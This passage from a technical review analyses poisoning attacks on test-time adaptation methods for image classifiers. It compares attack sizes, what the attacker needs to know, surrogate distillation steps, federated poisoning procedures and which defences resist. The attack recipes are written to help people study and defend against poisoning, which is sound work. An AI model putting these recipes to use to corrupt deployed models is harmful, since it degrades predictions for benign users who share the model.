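⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

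where α > 0 measures how well the two gradients agree and ζ ≥ 0 allows for some disagreement. (This α is unrelated to the update rate above.) Perry's attack exploited the same kind of inner product by making it negative. Zhou and colleagues assume the inequality only within a limited distance of the source weights, since they consider it unlikely to hold everywhere.

Under this and several other assumptions, they prove that a simple method taking one gradient step per batch recovers in a number of steps of order

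C / (B·α²·ε)

multiplied by a logarithmic term that depends on the size of the change. B is the batch size, and ε is the excess loss that counts as recovered, measured against the best result the unlabelled loss can reach near the source weights. C is 1 when successive images are independent and grows as they become more alike. Halving α quadruples the recovery time, while doubling the batch size halves it.

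Zhou and colleagues calculate C from a number ϱ between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the dependence between images fades:

C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

At ϱ = 0.25, C is 5, so recovery takes about five times as long as with independent images. If ζ is too large relative to α, recovery is not guaranteed, no matter how much time passes.

The theorem covers changes in the images, not poisoning, and it requires the weights to stay near those of the source model. By analogy, a model whose weights are still near the source model's after an attack should be able to recover on suitable benign images. If the attack has pushed the weights too far away, the theorem gives no guarantee.

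Zhou and colleagues measured positive agreement between the gradients on all three corruption benchmarks, and TENT improved accuracy on every corruption. When successive images were strongly related, the agreement turned negative and TENT collapsed. When agreement is negative, the updates tend to increase the true loss, so benign images can make the model worse.

### Collapsed models on later images

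Models that collapsed without an attacker provide a more direct test of whether ordinary images can help a model recover. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) ran TENT through the ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence. Accuracy was 12.35% on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, fell to 0.74% on the second, and never rose above 2.16% on any later one. On brightness, the eleventh corruption and a much easier one, TENT scored 1.48%, compared with 69.80% under a protocol that apparently restored the source model for each corruption. Thousands of easier, unpoisoned images thus failed to restore the model's accuracy.

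RoTTA's collapse lasted even longer in an experiment by Hoang and colleagues on CCC, the benchmark with slowly changing corruptions. RoTTA's error rounded to 100% from about step 33,500 until the run ended at step 80,000, a span of almost three million images. The unadapted model's error stayed at about 83%, so the images had not become harder.

Less severe damage can partly reverse without a reset. On the recurring ImageNet-C stream, the error of RMT, another student-teacher method, rose from 68.3% on the eighth visit to 76.8% on the fourteenth, then fell to 74.7% by the twentieth. It never exceeded the unadapted model's error of 82.0%. In the short experiment by Guha Majumdar and Saha, TENT's accuracy improved when a corruption returned.

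There may be no sharp boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable damage. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tracked TENT on CIFAR-10-W, a long stream of gradually changing images, and tested it on both the new images and the kind it was originally trained on. Once the model began to forget its original training, it also became worse at adapting to new images. If poisoning causes the same kind of forgetting, each attack could leave the model less able to recover from the next.

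A reset avoids the problem by discarding the damaged weights. Even an imperfect reset rule can help. In *Adapt in the Wild*, adding such a rule to TENT raised its average accuracy from 22.0% to 26.1%.

### Where the damage is stored

How long the damage lasts also depends on which part of the model is damaged. Running statistics are the easiest to repair, because new images overwrite them whether or not the model classifies those images correctly. In the experiments on PeTTA, each update replaced 5% of the running statistics, so half of any shift would disappear after 14 updates. But PeTTA and RoTTA compute those statistics from a memory bank, and poisoned images still in the bank would delay the recovery.

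The affine parameters in TENT and RPL have no such decay. If a poisoned batch raises one scale parameter from 1.00 to 1.05, neither method has a mechanism to restore it. It returns to 1.00 only if the gradients from later images happen to move it back, and those gradients come from the model's own predictions. The damage can therefore last indefinitely, even though a single benign batch replaces TENT's distorted batch statistics.

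A slowly moving teacher delays both damage and repair. With an averaging factor of 0.999, an attack lasting 40 updates replaces only about 4% of the teacher's weights with those of poisoned students. If the student then stayed damaged, that share would grow to about 42% over the next 500 updates, so accuracy could keep falling after the last poisoned image. But the mostly undamaged teacher would also correct the student, and the outcome depends on which of them changes faster. If the teacher becomes badly damaged, its damaged weights still make up half of the average after 693 updates, and the student keeps learning from its labels in the meantime.

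CoTTA may partly recover when benign batches separate the poisoned ones. When Su and colleagues spread the high-entropy attack evenly over the CIFAR-10-C stream, CoTTA's error rose by 1.1 points. When they concentrated the same amount of poison in a short period, it rose by 4.7 points. Su and colleagues instead propose that consecutive poisoned batches are better at misleading the updates. Since they report only averages over the stream, it is unclear whether CoTTA returned to normal after the burst.

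Anchoring to the source model helps correct the adapted model without relying on the adapted model's predictions. ROID does this by mixing some of the source weights back in after every step. If each mixture contained 1% source weights and later updates added no new damage, half of any displacement from the source weights would be gone after 69 steps. A model that kept learning from wrong predictions would recover less, because each update would add back some of the damage that the mixing removed.

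PeTTA anchors the predictions as well as the weights. It keeps a frozen copy of the source model and adds the loss

L = −Σ s_k log p_k

where s_k is the probability the source model gives to class k, and p_k is the adapted model's. The slope of this loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − s_k. Suppose a collapsed ten-class model gives "deer" a probability of 0.99 while the source model gives it 0.10. The anchor's slope for "deer" is +0.89, which pushes the probability down. The entropy slope is about −0.07, which pushes it up. The anchor is thus strongest where entropy provides almost no useful correction.

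| Average error over 20 visits (%) | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | 42.6 | 93.4 |
| Fixed penalty on weight changes | 42.0 | 92.9 |
| Prediction anchor only | 25.4 | 68.1 |
| Full PeTTA | 22.8 | 60.5 |

In this comparison by Hoang and colleagues, most of the improvement came from the prediction anchor, and the penalty on weight changes barely helped. The anchors were active from the start, so the comparison tested whether they prevent collapse. A model that had already collapsed might respond differently. The source model also misclassified most of the ImageNet-C images, so on many of them the prediction anchor would pull a damaged model towards a different wrong answer.

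## How many poisoned images are needed

Published attacks use anything from ten images to tens of thousands. Some of that range reflects real differences between adaptation methods, but researchers also count different things: all the images an attacker submits, the poisoned images in one batch, or the poisoned share of the stream. They also differ widely in how much they let an attack change each pixel.

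The table shows the main results converted to benign error. The noise, rotation-loss and entropy attacks are from Cong and colleagues, the Distribution Invading Attack from Wu and colleagues, the Notch and Balanced attacks from Su and colleagues, and Reusing Incorrect Predictions from Hoang and colleagues. The rotated photographs are from Perry, and the Feature Collapse Attack is from Rifat and colleagues.

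| Attack | Method and test images | Poisoned images | Poisoned share | Pixel limit | Benign error, without and with poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | DUA, clean CIFAR-100 | 10 | all | none | 23.8, 58.2 |
| Noise | DUA, glass-blurred CIFAR-10 | 20 | all | none | 41.9, 47.3 |
| Rotation loss | TTT, glass-blurred CIFAR-10 | 100 | all | 32/255 | 37.1, 74.0 |
| Rotated photographs | TTT, clean CIFAR-10 | about 1,000 | all | rotation only | 9.8, about 90 |
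| Entropy | TENT, glass-blurred CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | all | 32/255 | 36.1, 42.6 |
| Entropy, mixed stream | TENT, glass-blurred CIFAR-10 | about 1,600 | 20% | 32/255 | 6.6 points higher |
| Distribution Invading Attack | TENT, ImageNet-C | 20 per batch | 10% | none | 45.5, 75.0 |
| Feature Collapse Attack | TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 40 per batch | 20% | 8/255 | 19.7, 38.0 |
| Notch High Entropy | TENT, CIFAR-10-C | not stated | 10% | 77/255 | 20.7, 39.2 |
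| Balanced Low Entropy | CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | not stated | 50% | 77/255 | 16.5, 18.1 |
| Reusing Incorrect Predictions | CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | up to 32,000 | all | unaltered | 31.1, 34.2 |

Su and colleagues report the share of the stream that was poisoned, but not the number of poisoned images. CIFAR-10-C has 150,000 images at each severity level, so if the attacker and the benign users split that stream, poisoning half of it would take 75,000 images and poisoning a tenth would take 15,000. Su and colleagues did not report CoTTA's error with less than half the stream poisoned, and Hoang and colleagues did not test their attack on TENT.

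### The ten-image result

The smallest number of poisoned images in the table, ten, is also the most quoted. Cong and colleagues report in their abstract that ten images cut a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%, but they don't name the adaptation method there. They attribute the drop to TTT in their introduction, but in their results section they report it under the DUA experiments, on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100.

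The starting accuracy confirms that the model used DUA. Before adaptation, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.20% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 65.20% for the version built for TTT. The mistake is in both the preprint and the published paper.

According to the same sentence in the introduction, a TTT model lost 6.13 points when 10% of the images were poisoned. That figure is unlikely to be for clean images, because TTT lost only 4.93 points on those when each image had a 50% chance of being poisoned. It could be correct for one of the corruptions.

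Ten images had such a large effect partly because the model was new. In another experiment, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 noisy images lowered a new DUA model's accuracy on glass-blurred pictures by 5.4 points. After the model had processed 500 benign images, 20 noisy ones lowered it by only 0.7 points, and it took 100 to cause a 5-point loss. The difference comes from DUA's update rule, under which 20 images supply about 71% of a new model's running averages but only about 10% after 500 earlier images.

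The result does not carry over to TENT or CoTTA, which recompute their statistics from each batch.

### Images, updates and repeats

On glass-blurred images, the 50-image attack on TTT lowered accuracy almost 800 times as much per poisoned image as the 8,000-image attack on TENT. Per update, it lowered accuracy only about four times as much, because TENT updates once per batch of 200 images.

These averages don't show how the damage builds up. The first 100 poisoned images lowered TTT's accuracy by 36.9 points, and the next 300 lowered it by only 2 more because it was already down to 26%. TENT's accuracy fell faster later in the attack. The first ten poisoned batches, or 2,000 images, lowered it by 0.7 points, or about seven of the 1,000 test images, while the last ten lowered it by 2.8 points. A short test could therefore make TENT look safer than it is.

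Processing benign images first slowed the damage to TTT but did not prevent it. After 5,000 benign images, 400 poisoned ones still lowered its accuracy on glass-blurred images from 71.4% to 34.0%.

The counts for the Distribution Invading Attack are instead the number of images needed to control one prediction in one batch. Wu and colleagues reached almost 100% success against a model that only recomputes its statistics, using 64 poisoned images per batch of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 16 on ImageNet-C. The attacker must poison each batch they want to affect this way, so attacking 100 batches with 16 images each would take 1,600 images.

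The share of the batch that is poisoned probably matters more than the number of poisoned images, because each image has less effect on the batch statistics as the batch grows. Sixteen images out of 200 is 8%, or about five images in a batch of 64. Wu and colleagues used batches of 200 throughout these experiments, so they did not test this directly.

In Reusing Incorrect Predictions, the attacker resubmits the same misclassified pictures, so there are many more submissions than different pictures. At a single severity, impulse noise gives 1,000 pictures per class in CIFAR-10-C and 100 in CIFAR-100-C. If the attacker used only one class at one severity, as the setup suggests, 100 labelled pictures were enough for the CIFAR-100-C attack.

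### Mixing poisoned and benign images

Cong and colleagues also tested streams that mixed clean and poisoned images. They sent TENT 40 batches in which each "test sample" had a fixed chance of being poisoned. It is unclear whether they applied that chance to each image or to each whole batch. Either way, a 20% chance gives about 1,600 poisoned images among 8,000.

At that level, TENT lost 2.9 points of accuracy on original pictures, 6.6 on glass-blurred ones, 4.9 on foggy ones and 11.6 on low-contrast ones. These losses include gains that TENT would have made without the poison. In a related experiment, 40 benign batches raised its accuracy on glass-blurred pictures from 63.9% to 68.9%. If the unpoisoned model in the mixing experiment did equally well, a 6.6-point loss would leave the poisoned one at about 62.3%, which is 1.6 points below its starting accuracy.

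Poisoning all 40 batches left accuracy at 57.4%, 11.5 points below that of the model that received 40 benign batches. One-fifth of the poison thus caused more than half of this loss.

The mixed stream for TTT held only 100 images. Accuracy on clean images was 93.43% without poison, 88.50% when each image in the stream had a 50% chance of being poisoned, and 86.60% when that chance was 80%.

### Smaller shares of a long stream

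Su and colleagues poisoned half of the stream in their main experiments and tested smaller shares on three methods in an appendix. The table shows the increase in benign error over the same method without an attack.

| Method and attack | 10% poisoned (points) | 20% poisoned (points) | 50% poisoned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, Notch High Entropy | 18.48 | 41.80 | 54.14 |
| TENT, Balanced Low Entropy | 1.72 | 7.21 | 34.35 |
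| EATA, Notch High Entropy | 1.60 | 2.34 | 11.70 |
| EATA, Balanced Low Entropy | 4.21 | 10.53 | 27.17 |
| SAR, Notch High Entropy | 0.38 | 1.84 | 5.62 |
| SAR, Balanced Low Entropy | 0.95 | 2.40 | 7.86 |

The mildest test used one poisoned image for every nine benign ones (a 10% share), while the main experiments used one for every benign image (50%). That is nine times as much poison per benign image, even though the poisoned share is only five times as large.

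Su and colleagues conclude that both attacks are effective at every share of poisoned images, but at 10% only one of the six combinations, the high-entropy attack on TENT, raised the error by more than 5 points. At 20%, that attack already caused more than three-quarters of the increase seen at 50%. The balanced attack on TENT had a small effect at 10% and an effect about 20 times as large at 50%.

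Another possible threshold is the share of poisoned images at which the adapted model makes more errors than the unadapted one, whose error was 43.81%. Under the high-entropy attack, TENT crossed this threshold between 10% of the stream poisoned (39.20% error) and 20% (62.19%). Under the balanced attack, EATA crossed it between 20% (28.29%) and 50% (45.20%). SAR's error stayed below 27% throughout.

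TENT lost far more accuracy here, with 20% of the images poisoned, than in the mixing experiment by Cong and colleagues. The newer attack is designed to cause wrong predictions as well as uncertain ones, it may change each pixel more, and the stream is probably much longer. The percentage of poisoned images therefore means little without the length of the stream and the type of attack.

### How much each pixel may change

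An attacker can also trade the number of images against the size of the changes to each one. In an appendix to their preprint, Cong and colleagues compared perturbation budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. They sent 100 images each to TTT and DUA, and 40 batches each to TENT and RPL, then measured accuracy on foggy pictures. Larger changes lowered accuracy more for all four adaptation methods.

The ten-image attack on DUA did not strictly limit pixel changes to 32/255. It multiplies random noise with a variance of 0.8 by 32/255 and adds the result to the image, so about 26% of the pixel changes exceed 32/255 before any adjustment to keep the pixel values valid.

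Wu and colleagues tested the Distribution Invading Attack on ImageNet-C with five poisoned images per batch and found that it worked about as well with pixel changes limited to 32/255 as with no limit. A stricter limit of 8/255 doubled the number of poisoned images needed for near-certain success.

Su and colleagues state a limit of 77/255 on the change to any pixel, but their printed algorithm does not enforce it and only keeps pixels within the valid range. Its 40 steps, each 0.01 of the full range, could change a pixel by as much as 0.4, or 102/255. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the changes could exceed the stated limit by about a third.

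Another of their experiments suggests that TENT would also be vulnerable under a tighter limit. With only ten optimisation steps, the high-entropy attack still raised TENT's error to 66.95%, compared with 73.86% at 40 steps. If each step was still 0.01, no pixel changed by more than 0.1 (about 26/255), which is less than the limit Cong and colleagues used. EATA was more sensitive to the number of steps. Under the balanced attack, its error was 39.70% with 20 steps and 45.20% with 40.

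The attacker runs these steps on a surrogate model, so they do not add to the number of submissions. An attacker with more computing time can make each image more harmful without submitting more images.

### Concentrated and evenly spread attacks

Su and colleagues also compared spreading the poison evenly through the stream with concentrating the same share in a short period. They tested five attacks both ways on each of three benchmarks. Concentrating the poison caused a larger average increase in benign error in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but the difference was usually less than 2 points.

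RPL was much more sensitive to the timing of the poisoned images in one case. On CIFAR-10-C, the entropy attack of 2023 raised RPL's error by 1.4 points when the images were spread evenly and by 12.0 points when they were concentrated. The high-entropy attack on the same dataset raised TENT's error by similar amounts either way, 54.1 and 55.6 points.

Concentrating the poisoned images sometimes weakened an attack. The adapted Distribution Invading Attack raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C by 6.3 points when the images were spread evenly, but by 3.6 when they were concentrated. On CIFAR-100-C, concentration reduced the balanced attack's average effect from 10.9 to 9.5 points, although TENT and RPL were already unstable there without poison.

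Spreading out the high-entropy images therefore weakens the attack on TENT only slightly, but removes most of the small effect that a concentrated attack has on CoTTA.

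## What the attacker needs to know

Images crafted on a surrogate model are likely to work only if the surrogate resembles the target, which depends on what the attacker knows. The labels "white-box" and "grey-box" each bundle several kinds of knowledge:

- The current weights let the attacker calculate how the model will respond to an image.
- The original weights give the attacker a ready-made surrogate.
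- The architecture is the network's layout. An attacker with either set of weights normally knows this too.
- The adaptation method determines what the model will try to learn from an image.
- The training data, or similar images, let the attacker train a surrogate from scratch.
- Other users' images let the attacker tailor the poison to a particular batch.
- The answers to the attacker's own queries reveal how the model has changed. A service may return a probability for every class or only a label.

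The table shows what each attack requires. The trigger attack is from Nguyen and Nguyen, and the federated attack is from *FedPoisonTTP*.

| Attack | Current weights | Original weights | Architecture | Adaptation method | Training data | Others' images | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated photographs | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Distribution Invading Attack | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
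| Noise against DUA | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Rotation-loss and entropy attacks | no | no | no | yes | similar images | no | no |
| Notch and Balanced attacks | no | yes | yes | helpful | no | no | probabilities |
| Trigger attack | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Reusing Incorrect Predictions | no | no | no | no | no | no | labels |
| Federated attack | shared model only | no | yes | helpful | no | no | no |

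No item is necessary for every attack, so keeping one kind of information secret would not stop them all.

An attacker using the Distribution Invading Attack can ignore the adaptation method only when the network uses batch normalisation. Wu and colleagues note that without batch normalisation, the attacker has to know the method in order to simulate the weight update.

The Feature Collapse Attack by Rifat and colleagues works with either set of weights. It also uses other users' images, although Nguyen and Nguyen list it as not needing them.

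### One attack with two labels

Hoang and colleagues call the attack by Cong and colleagues white-box, while Su and colleagues call it grey-box, as do Nguyen and Nguyen. The table shows that Cong and colleagues' attacker has much less information than "white-box" implies.

Hoang and colleagues list three requirements for this attack: the model's weights, other users' images, and data from the same source as the training set. Only the last is close to what Cong and colleagues assume. Hoang and colleagues also define white-box broadly enough to include anyone who has the source model. That definition would cover the attackers in the other two papers, but not Cong and colleagues' attacker, who trains a separate surrogate.

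"Grey-box" is the better label for Cong and colleagues' attacker, but only in a loose sense. Su and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the architecture and original weights, and Cong and colleagues' attacker knows neither. Su and colleagues are also inconsistent about what their attacker knows, since they describe the surrogate in one appendix as a separate network with a different architecture but say in another that the attacker can obtain the source model.

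Cong and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the adaptation method. This is the clearest way their attacker fails Hoang and colleagues' strict definition of a black-box attack, which rules out that knowledge. Cong and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing adaptation methods to ciphers, which designers publish so that others can look for weaknesses. They also expect operators to settle on a few leading methods. The attacker may not need to know the exact method, since the same poisoned images worked against both TENT and RPL.

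In some experiments, however, the attacker had more information than the stated assumptions allow. The surrogate for TTT was a ResNet-18 that split into branches for its two tasks after the third block. One of the targets, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, had the same layout. The attacks on TENT and RPL used a VGG-11 surrogate against ResNet targets, so they are better evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture.

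Cong and colleagues say they trained the surrogate on ImageNet images that did not overlap with the target's training set. But Su and colleagues, citing the released code, say the VGG-11 surrogate was trained on CIFAR-10's training images. If Su and colleagues are right, the attacker had the target's training data in that experiment.

### Keeping up with a changing model

A copy of the source model becomes outdated as the target adapts. Su and colleagues keep the copy up to date by training it to match the target's answers, a technique called distillation:

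1. The attacker starts with a copy of the source model as the surrogate.
2. The attacker crafts a batch of poisoned images on the surrogate and submits them.
3. For each image, the target returns a probability for every class.
4. The attacker takes ten gradient steps that bring the surrogate's predictions on those images closer to the target's.
5. The attacker uses the updated surrogate to craft the next batch.

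The poisoned images double as test queries, so the attacker doesn't have to submit anything extra. The loss in step 4 is

L_dist = (1/n)·Σ_i ½·[KL(p_i ‖ q_i) + KL(q_i ‖ p_i)]

where n is the number of poisoned images in the batch, p_i is the target's list of probabilities for image i, and q_i is the surrogate's. As before, KL measures the difference between two distributions:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

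Suppose there are two classes, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4. The first divergence is 0.226 and the second 0.311, so the loss is 0.269. Training the surrogate moves its probabilities towards 0.9 and 0.1, where the loss is zero.

Both models already choose the same class in this example, so if the service returned only that label, the attacker couldn't tell 0.6 from 0.9. This method of distillation therefore needs the full probabilities, which is a stronger assumption than access to the label alone.

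Su and colleagues use both directions of the divergence because each penalises different mismatches, but using only the first term made little difference. TENT's error under the high-entropy attack rose from 73.86% to 74.35%, and EATA's error under the balanced attack fell from 45.20% to 43.99%.

The surrogate still lags behind the target. TENT returns its predictions for each batch before it updates, so the predictions don't reflect that update. The target may also adapt to benign images before the attacker's next batch. If the attacker supplies one batch in ten, the target processes nine benign batches between corrections to the surrogate.

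The loss also compares the models only on poisoned images. Two networks with different weights can agree on those images but disagree on others. Su and colleagues' surrogate began with the target's original weights, which probably made a close match easier. They did not test distillation with a surrogate that started from an unrelated model.

### How much the current weights add

Su and colleagues compared poison crafted on the original model, the updated surrogate and the target's current weights. The attacker never saw other users' images in these tests. "Feature matching" is the penalty that keeps a poisoned image's internal features close to those of the clean original.

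| Benign error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | No attack | Original model | Updated surrogate | Current weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, high-entropy attack, no feature matching | 19.72 | 63.00 | 72.77 | 72.01 |
| TENT, high-entropy attack, feature matching | 19.72 | 37.27 | 73.86 | 73.62 |
| EATA, balanced attack, feature matching | 18.03 | 23.28 | 45.20 | 52.32 |
| SAR, balanced attack, feature matching | 18.94 | 21.86 | 26.80 | 27.38 |

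An attacker with only the original model could still do great damage to TENT. Against EATA, the balanced attack raised the error by only about 5 points with the original model, compared with 27 points with the surrogate and 34 with the current weights.

This comparison varies with the kind of poison. With feature matching, even the high-entropy attack on TENT depended heavily on having an up-to-date model. It is fairer to compare the most harmful poison the attacker could make from each model. By that measure, poison made from the original model caused about 80% of the largest increase in error seen for TENT, but only 35% for SAR and 17% for EATA.

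On CIFAR-100-C, the figures were 79% for TENT, 63% for SAR and 40% for EATA. Knowing the model's current state therefore mattered more against SAR and EATA, which filter their inputs, than against TENT, although the difference was smaller on this benchmark.

Filtering is a plausible explanation. TENT learns from every image, including poison crafted on an outdated model. EATA and SAR use the current model to discard images whose predictions are too uncertain. An image that makes the original model confidently wrong may produce an uncertain prediction from the adapted one, and the filter would then reject it.

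Feature matching can fail for a similar reason. The adapted model may compute different features from the original, so matching the original's features could restrict the attack without giving the poison ordinary features in the adapted model. That would explain why feature matching lowered TENT's error from 63.00% to 37.27% when the attacker used the original model.

The updated surrogate was nearly as useful to the attacker as the current weights, and slightly more useful against TENT. Hiding the current weights therefore gives an operator little protection if the service returns full probabilities and the attacker knows the original model.

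### What a black-box attacker still needs

The realism of a grey-box attack depends on where the operator got the model. Many source models are public, but Hoang and colleagues point out that commercial services rarely reveal their source model or its training data. An operator might also train a public model further on private images, so the attacker would have a related model but not the operator's weights.

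Hoang and colleagues' own attack, Reusing Incorrect Predictions, avoids this problem because it needs no surrogate. But the attacker still has to have labelled images or check the model's predictions by hand, and needs enough images that the model gets wrong. At the unadapted model's error rates, filling a batch of 64 with misclassified images would take about 88 noisy images from CIFAR-10-C or about 160 from CIFAR-100-C. An attacker with fewer images would have to repeat some within a batch.

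The attacker also needs to see the service's predictions. Labels are enough, so hiding the probabilities would not stop this attack, although it would hinder distillation. Hoang and colleagues suggest that an attacker who also saw the probabilities could do more damage. A system that acts on its predictions without showing them to the person who supplied the image would be harder to attack this way. Cong and colleagues' images could still work against such a system, but the attacker would not know whether they were working.

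Finally, the attacker needs sustained access to the stream. In the experiments, the black-box attacker supplied every batch, whereas Su and colleagues gave their attacker at most half of the stream. The black-box attack therefore requires the least knowledge of the model but the most control over its inputs, so it is not more realistic in every respect.

The change that each query makes to the model is an obstacle for Su and colleagues' attacker, but Reusing Incorrect Predictions depends on it.

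### Attacks on models that share updates

In a federated system, many devices or organisations, called clients, improve a shared model without sending their images to a central server. In the version that *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies, the server sends the shared model to the clients, and each client adapts it to its own unlabelled images. The clients then return their weight changes, and the server combines them:

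θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η·Σ_i w_i·Δ_i

Here θ_t is the shared model in round t, Δ_i is the change from client i, w_i is that client's share of the images, and η is a step size. A malicious client can therefore harm people whose images never enter the same model as its own images.

*FedPoisonTTP* calls its attacker grey-box, although the attacker receives the current shared weights whenever the server sends them out. The attacker does not see the other clients' images, their individual updates or the models they have adapted locally. To craft the poison, the attacker therefore tries to predict the next shared model:

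1. The attacker averages the changes in the shared model over the last few rounds and subtracts an estimate of their own contribution. The result, Δ_others, estimates what the other clients will contribute next.
2. The attacker predicts the next model as θ̂_{t+1} = θ_t + η·(Δ_others + Δ_own), where Δ_own is the update that a candidate set of poisoned images would produce.
3. The attacker changes the pixels to make the predicted model perform worse, using Su and colleagues' attack objectives and a simpler form of feature matching.
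4. When the server sends out the real model, the attacker compares its predictions with those of the predicted model on some clean images, and corrects the method of prediction.

Suppose η is 1 and one weight has gone from 1.00 to 1.02 to 1.04, an average change of 0.02 per round. If the attacker contributed 0.005 of that change, the others contributed 0.015. If the attacker's next update adds 0.03, the predicted weight is 1.04 + 0.015 + 0.03 = 1.085.

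The formula in step 2 adds the attacker's update at full weight, but a server that averaged ten equal clients would give it a tenth of that weight. The correction in step 4 might compensate for this.

*FedPoisonTTP* describes a single malicious client, but in its main experiments five of the ten clients were malicious. Half of the images in those clients' batches were poisoned, which is a quarter of all images. The error rates in the table cover all ten clients when there is no attack, but only the five benign clients when there is one. In the "shared" rows, the server combined updates with FedAvg, the standard averaging method.

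| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 43.49 | 43.34 | 45.72 | 46.76 |
| TENT, not shared | 18.92 | 19.03 | 31.41 | 32.82 |
| TENT, shared | 18.81 | 22.05 | 31.87 | 44.85 |
| CoTTA, not shared | 18.22 | 21.55 | 33.76 | 38.27 |
| CoTTA, shared | 18.39 | 25.18 | 34.06 | 49.33 |

The damage spread to benign clients through shared updates, especially on CIFAR-100-C, where CoTTA performed worse than the unadapted model. Three other ways of combining updates gave almost the same results as FedAvg.

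Poisoning seems to harm CoTTA more than TENT, which *FedPoisonTTP* attributes to the larger number of weights that CoTTA updates. But CoTTA's error also rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.5 on CIFAR-100-C when the clients shared nothing and poison could not spread between them. Differences between the two groups of clients may explain part of this rise, though the unadapted model's error changed by at most about a point.

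Beyond the increases seen without sharing, the attack raised TENT's error by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11.6 on CIFAR-100-C, and CoTTA's by 3.5 and 10.8. The two methods were about equally vulnerable on this measure.

*FedPoisonTTP* also compares this attacker with a white-box one and concludes that white-box attacks consistently do more damage, but its figures for TENT show very little difference. Across eight types of poison and two benchmarks, the white-box attacker did more harm to benign clients in 12 of 16 comparisons, but never by more than 0.6 points. The largest gap was 1.9 points, in a comparison where the grey-box attacker did more harm. The small differences make sense because even the grey-box attacker regularly receives the shared model's current weights.

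## Which adaptation methods resist poisoning, and why

When half of the CIFAR-10-C stream was poisoned, the high-entropy attack raised TENT's benign error by 54 points and CoTTA's by about one. TENT sharpens its own current predictions, while CoTTA learns from a slowly moving teacher, averages the teacher's predictions over altered copies of uncertain images, and restores some source weights at random. To test these differences separately, Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation and added protections one at a time.

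### Adding protections one at a time

The table shows benign error on CIFAR-10-C under the balanced attack, which produces confident errors, and the high-entropy attack. The unadapted model's error was 43.81%.

| Protections added to entropy minimisation | Balanced attack (%) | High-entropy attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 73.86 |
| Entropy threshold | 46.24 | 35.86 |
| Threshold, altered copies | 24.01 | 20.05 |
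| Threshold, altered copies, teacher | 20.22 | 19.76 |
| Threshold, altered copies, teacher, restoration | 20.41 | 20.30 |
| Restoration only | 29.68 | 50.68 |

Altered copies brought the largest improvement against the balanced attack, while the threshold helped most against the high-entropy attack. But Su and colleagues added the protections in only one order. Little damage remained by the time they added the weight-averaged teacher, so its small contribution doesn't mean that averaging weights is a weak protection.

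They also don't report the error without poison at each step, so the table doesn't show how much the protections raise error in ordinary use. For a rough comparison, the paper that introduced CoTTA reports an error of 20.4% for a model that recomputed its batch statistics but learned nothing, on the same sequence of corruptions and with the same type of network. Poison in separate batches could not have harmed that model. The most protected versions in the table did about as well as it did, so the protections may have worked partly by preventing the model from learning much.

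CoTTA itself did better, with an error of about 18% under both attacks, so it seems to have kept some of the benefit of learning.

### Rejecting undecided predictions

The threshold excludes an image from training if its entropy exceeds 0.05·log K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 0.115, so an image is kept only if its leading class has a probability of at least about 98%. This removes most high-entropy poison, along with the moderately uncertain images that would cause TENT's largest updates.

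Confident errors can pass the filter's threshold. Under the balanced attack, the filtered model still did worse than the unadapted one. CoTTA has no such filter, so its resistance must come from something else.

Other attacks also produce low-entropy poison. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the filters from EATA and SoTTA, a method that trains only on confident images. They poisoned 20% of each batch using the objectives of the Distribution Invading Attack. At least 15% of the images that passed the filters were poisoned, so a poisoned image was at least 70% as likely to pass as a benign one. Nguyen and Nguyen found that the poisoned images in their trigger attack had lower entropy than benign images.

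Filtering is also limited when poisoned and benign images share a batch, because a rejected image is excluded from the weight update but has already passed through the normalisation layers and affected the batch's mean and variance. On CIFAR-10-C, the Feature Collapse Attack by Rifat and colleagues raised benign error almost as much for methods that filter images (17.1 to 18.1 points for EATA, SAR and SoTTA) as for those that don't (18.2 points for TENT and 18.9 for a model that only recomputed its normalisation statistics).

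The evidence is mixed on whether filtering increases error when no inputs are poisoned. EATA and SAR had slightly lower error than TENT in the experiments by Su and colleagues, but EATA's error was 3.3 points higher than TENT's in those by Rifat and colleagues. These methods differ from TENT in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. A very strict filter could also exclude the difficult pictures that the model most needs to adapt to.

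### The conflict over altered copies

Su and colleagues augmented each image as CoTTA does and trained the model to make consistent predictions on the original and its altered copies. Adding this step to the threshold lowered benign error by 22 points under the balanced attack and by 16 under the high-entropy attack.

Hoang and colleagues found the opposite with Reusing Incorrect Predictions, their attack that resubmits unaltered images the model has misclassified. They tested a simplified student-teacher method that updates only the affine parameters, and altered images with colour changes, shifts or distortions, and flips at five levels of strength. Stronger alterations made the attack more damaging. Training objectives that used no altered copies, including TENT's entropy objective, resisted the attack better.

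A likely explanation, which neither paper tests, is that altered copies affect the two kinds of poison differently. Pixel noise misleads the model through a fine pattern fitted to one exact image. Blurring or shifting the image disturbs that pattern, so the model may classify the copies correctly. A clean photograph that the model misclassifies has no such pattern, so the model is likely to misclassify many of its copies too. Training on those copies spreads the mistake to similar images.

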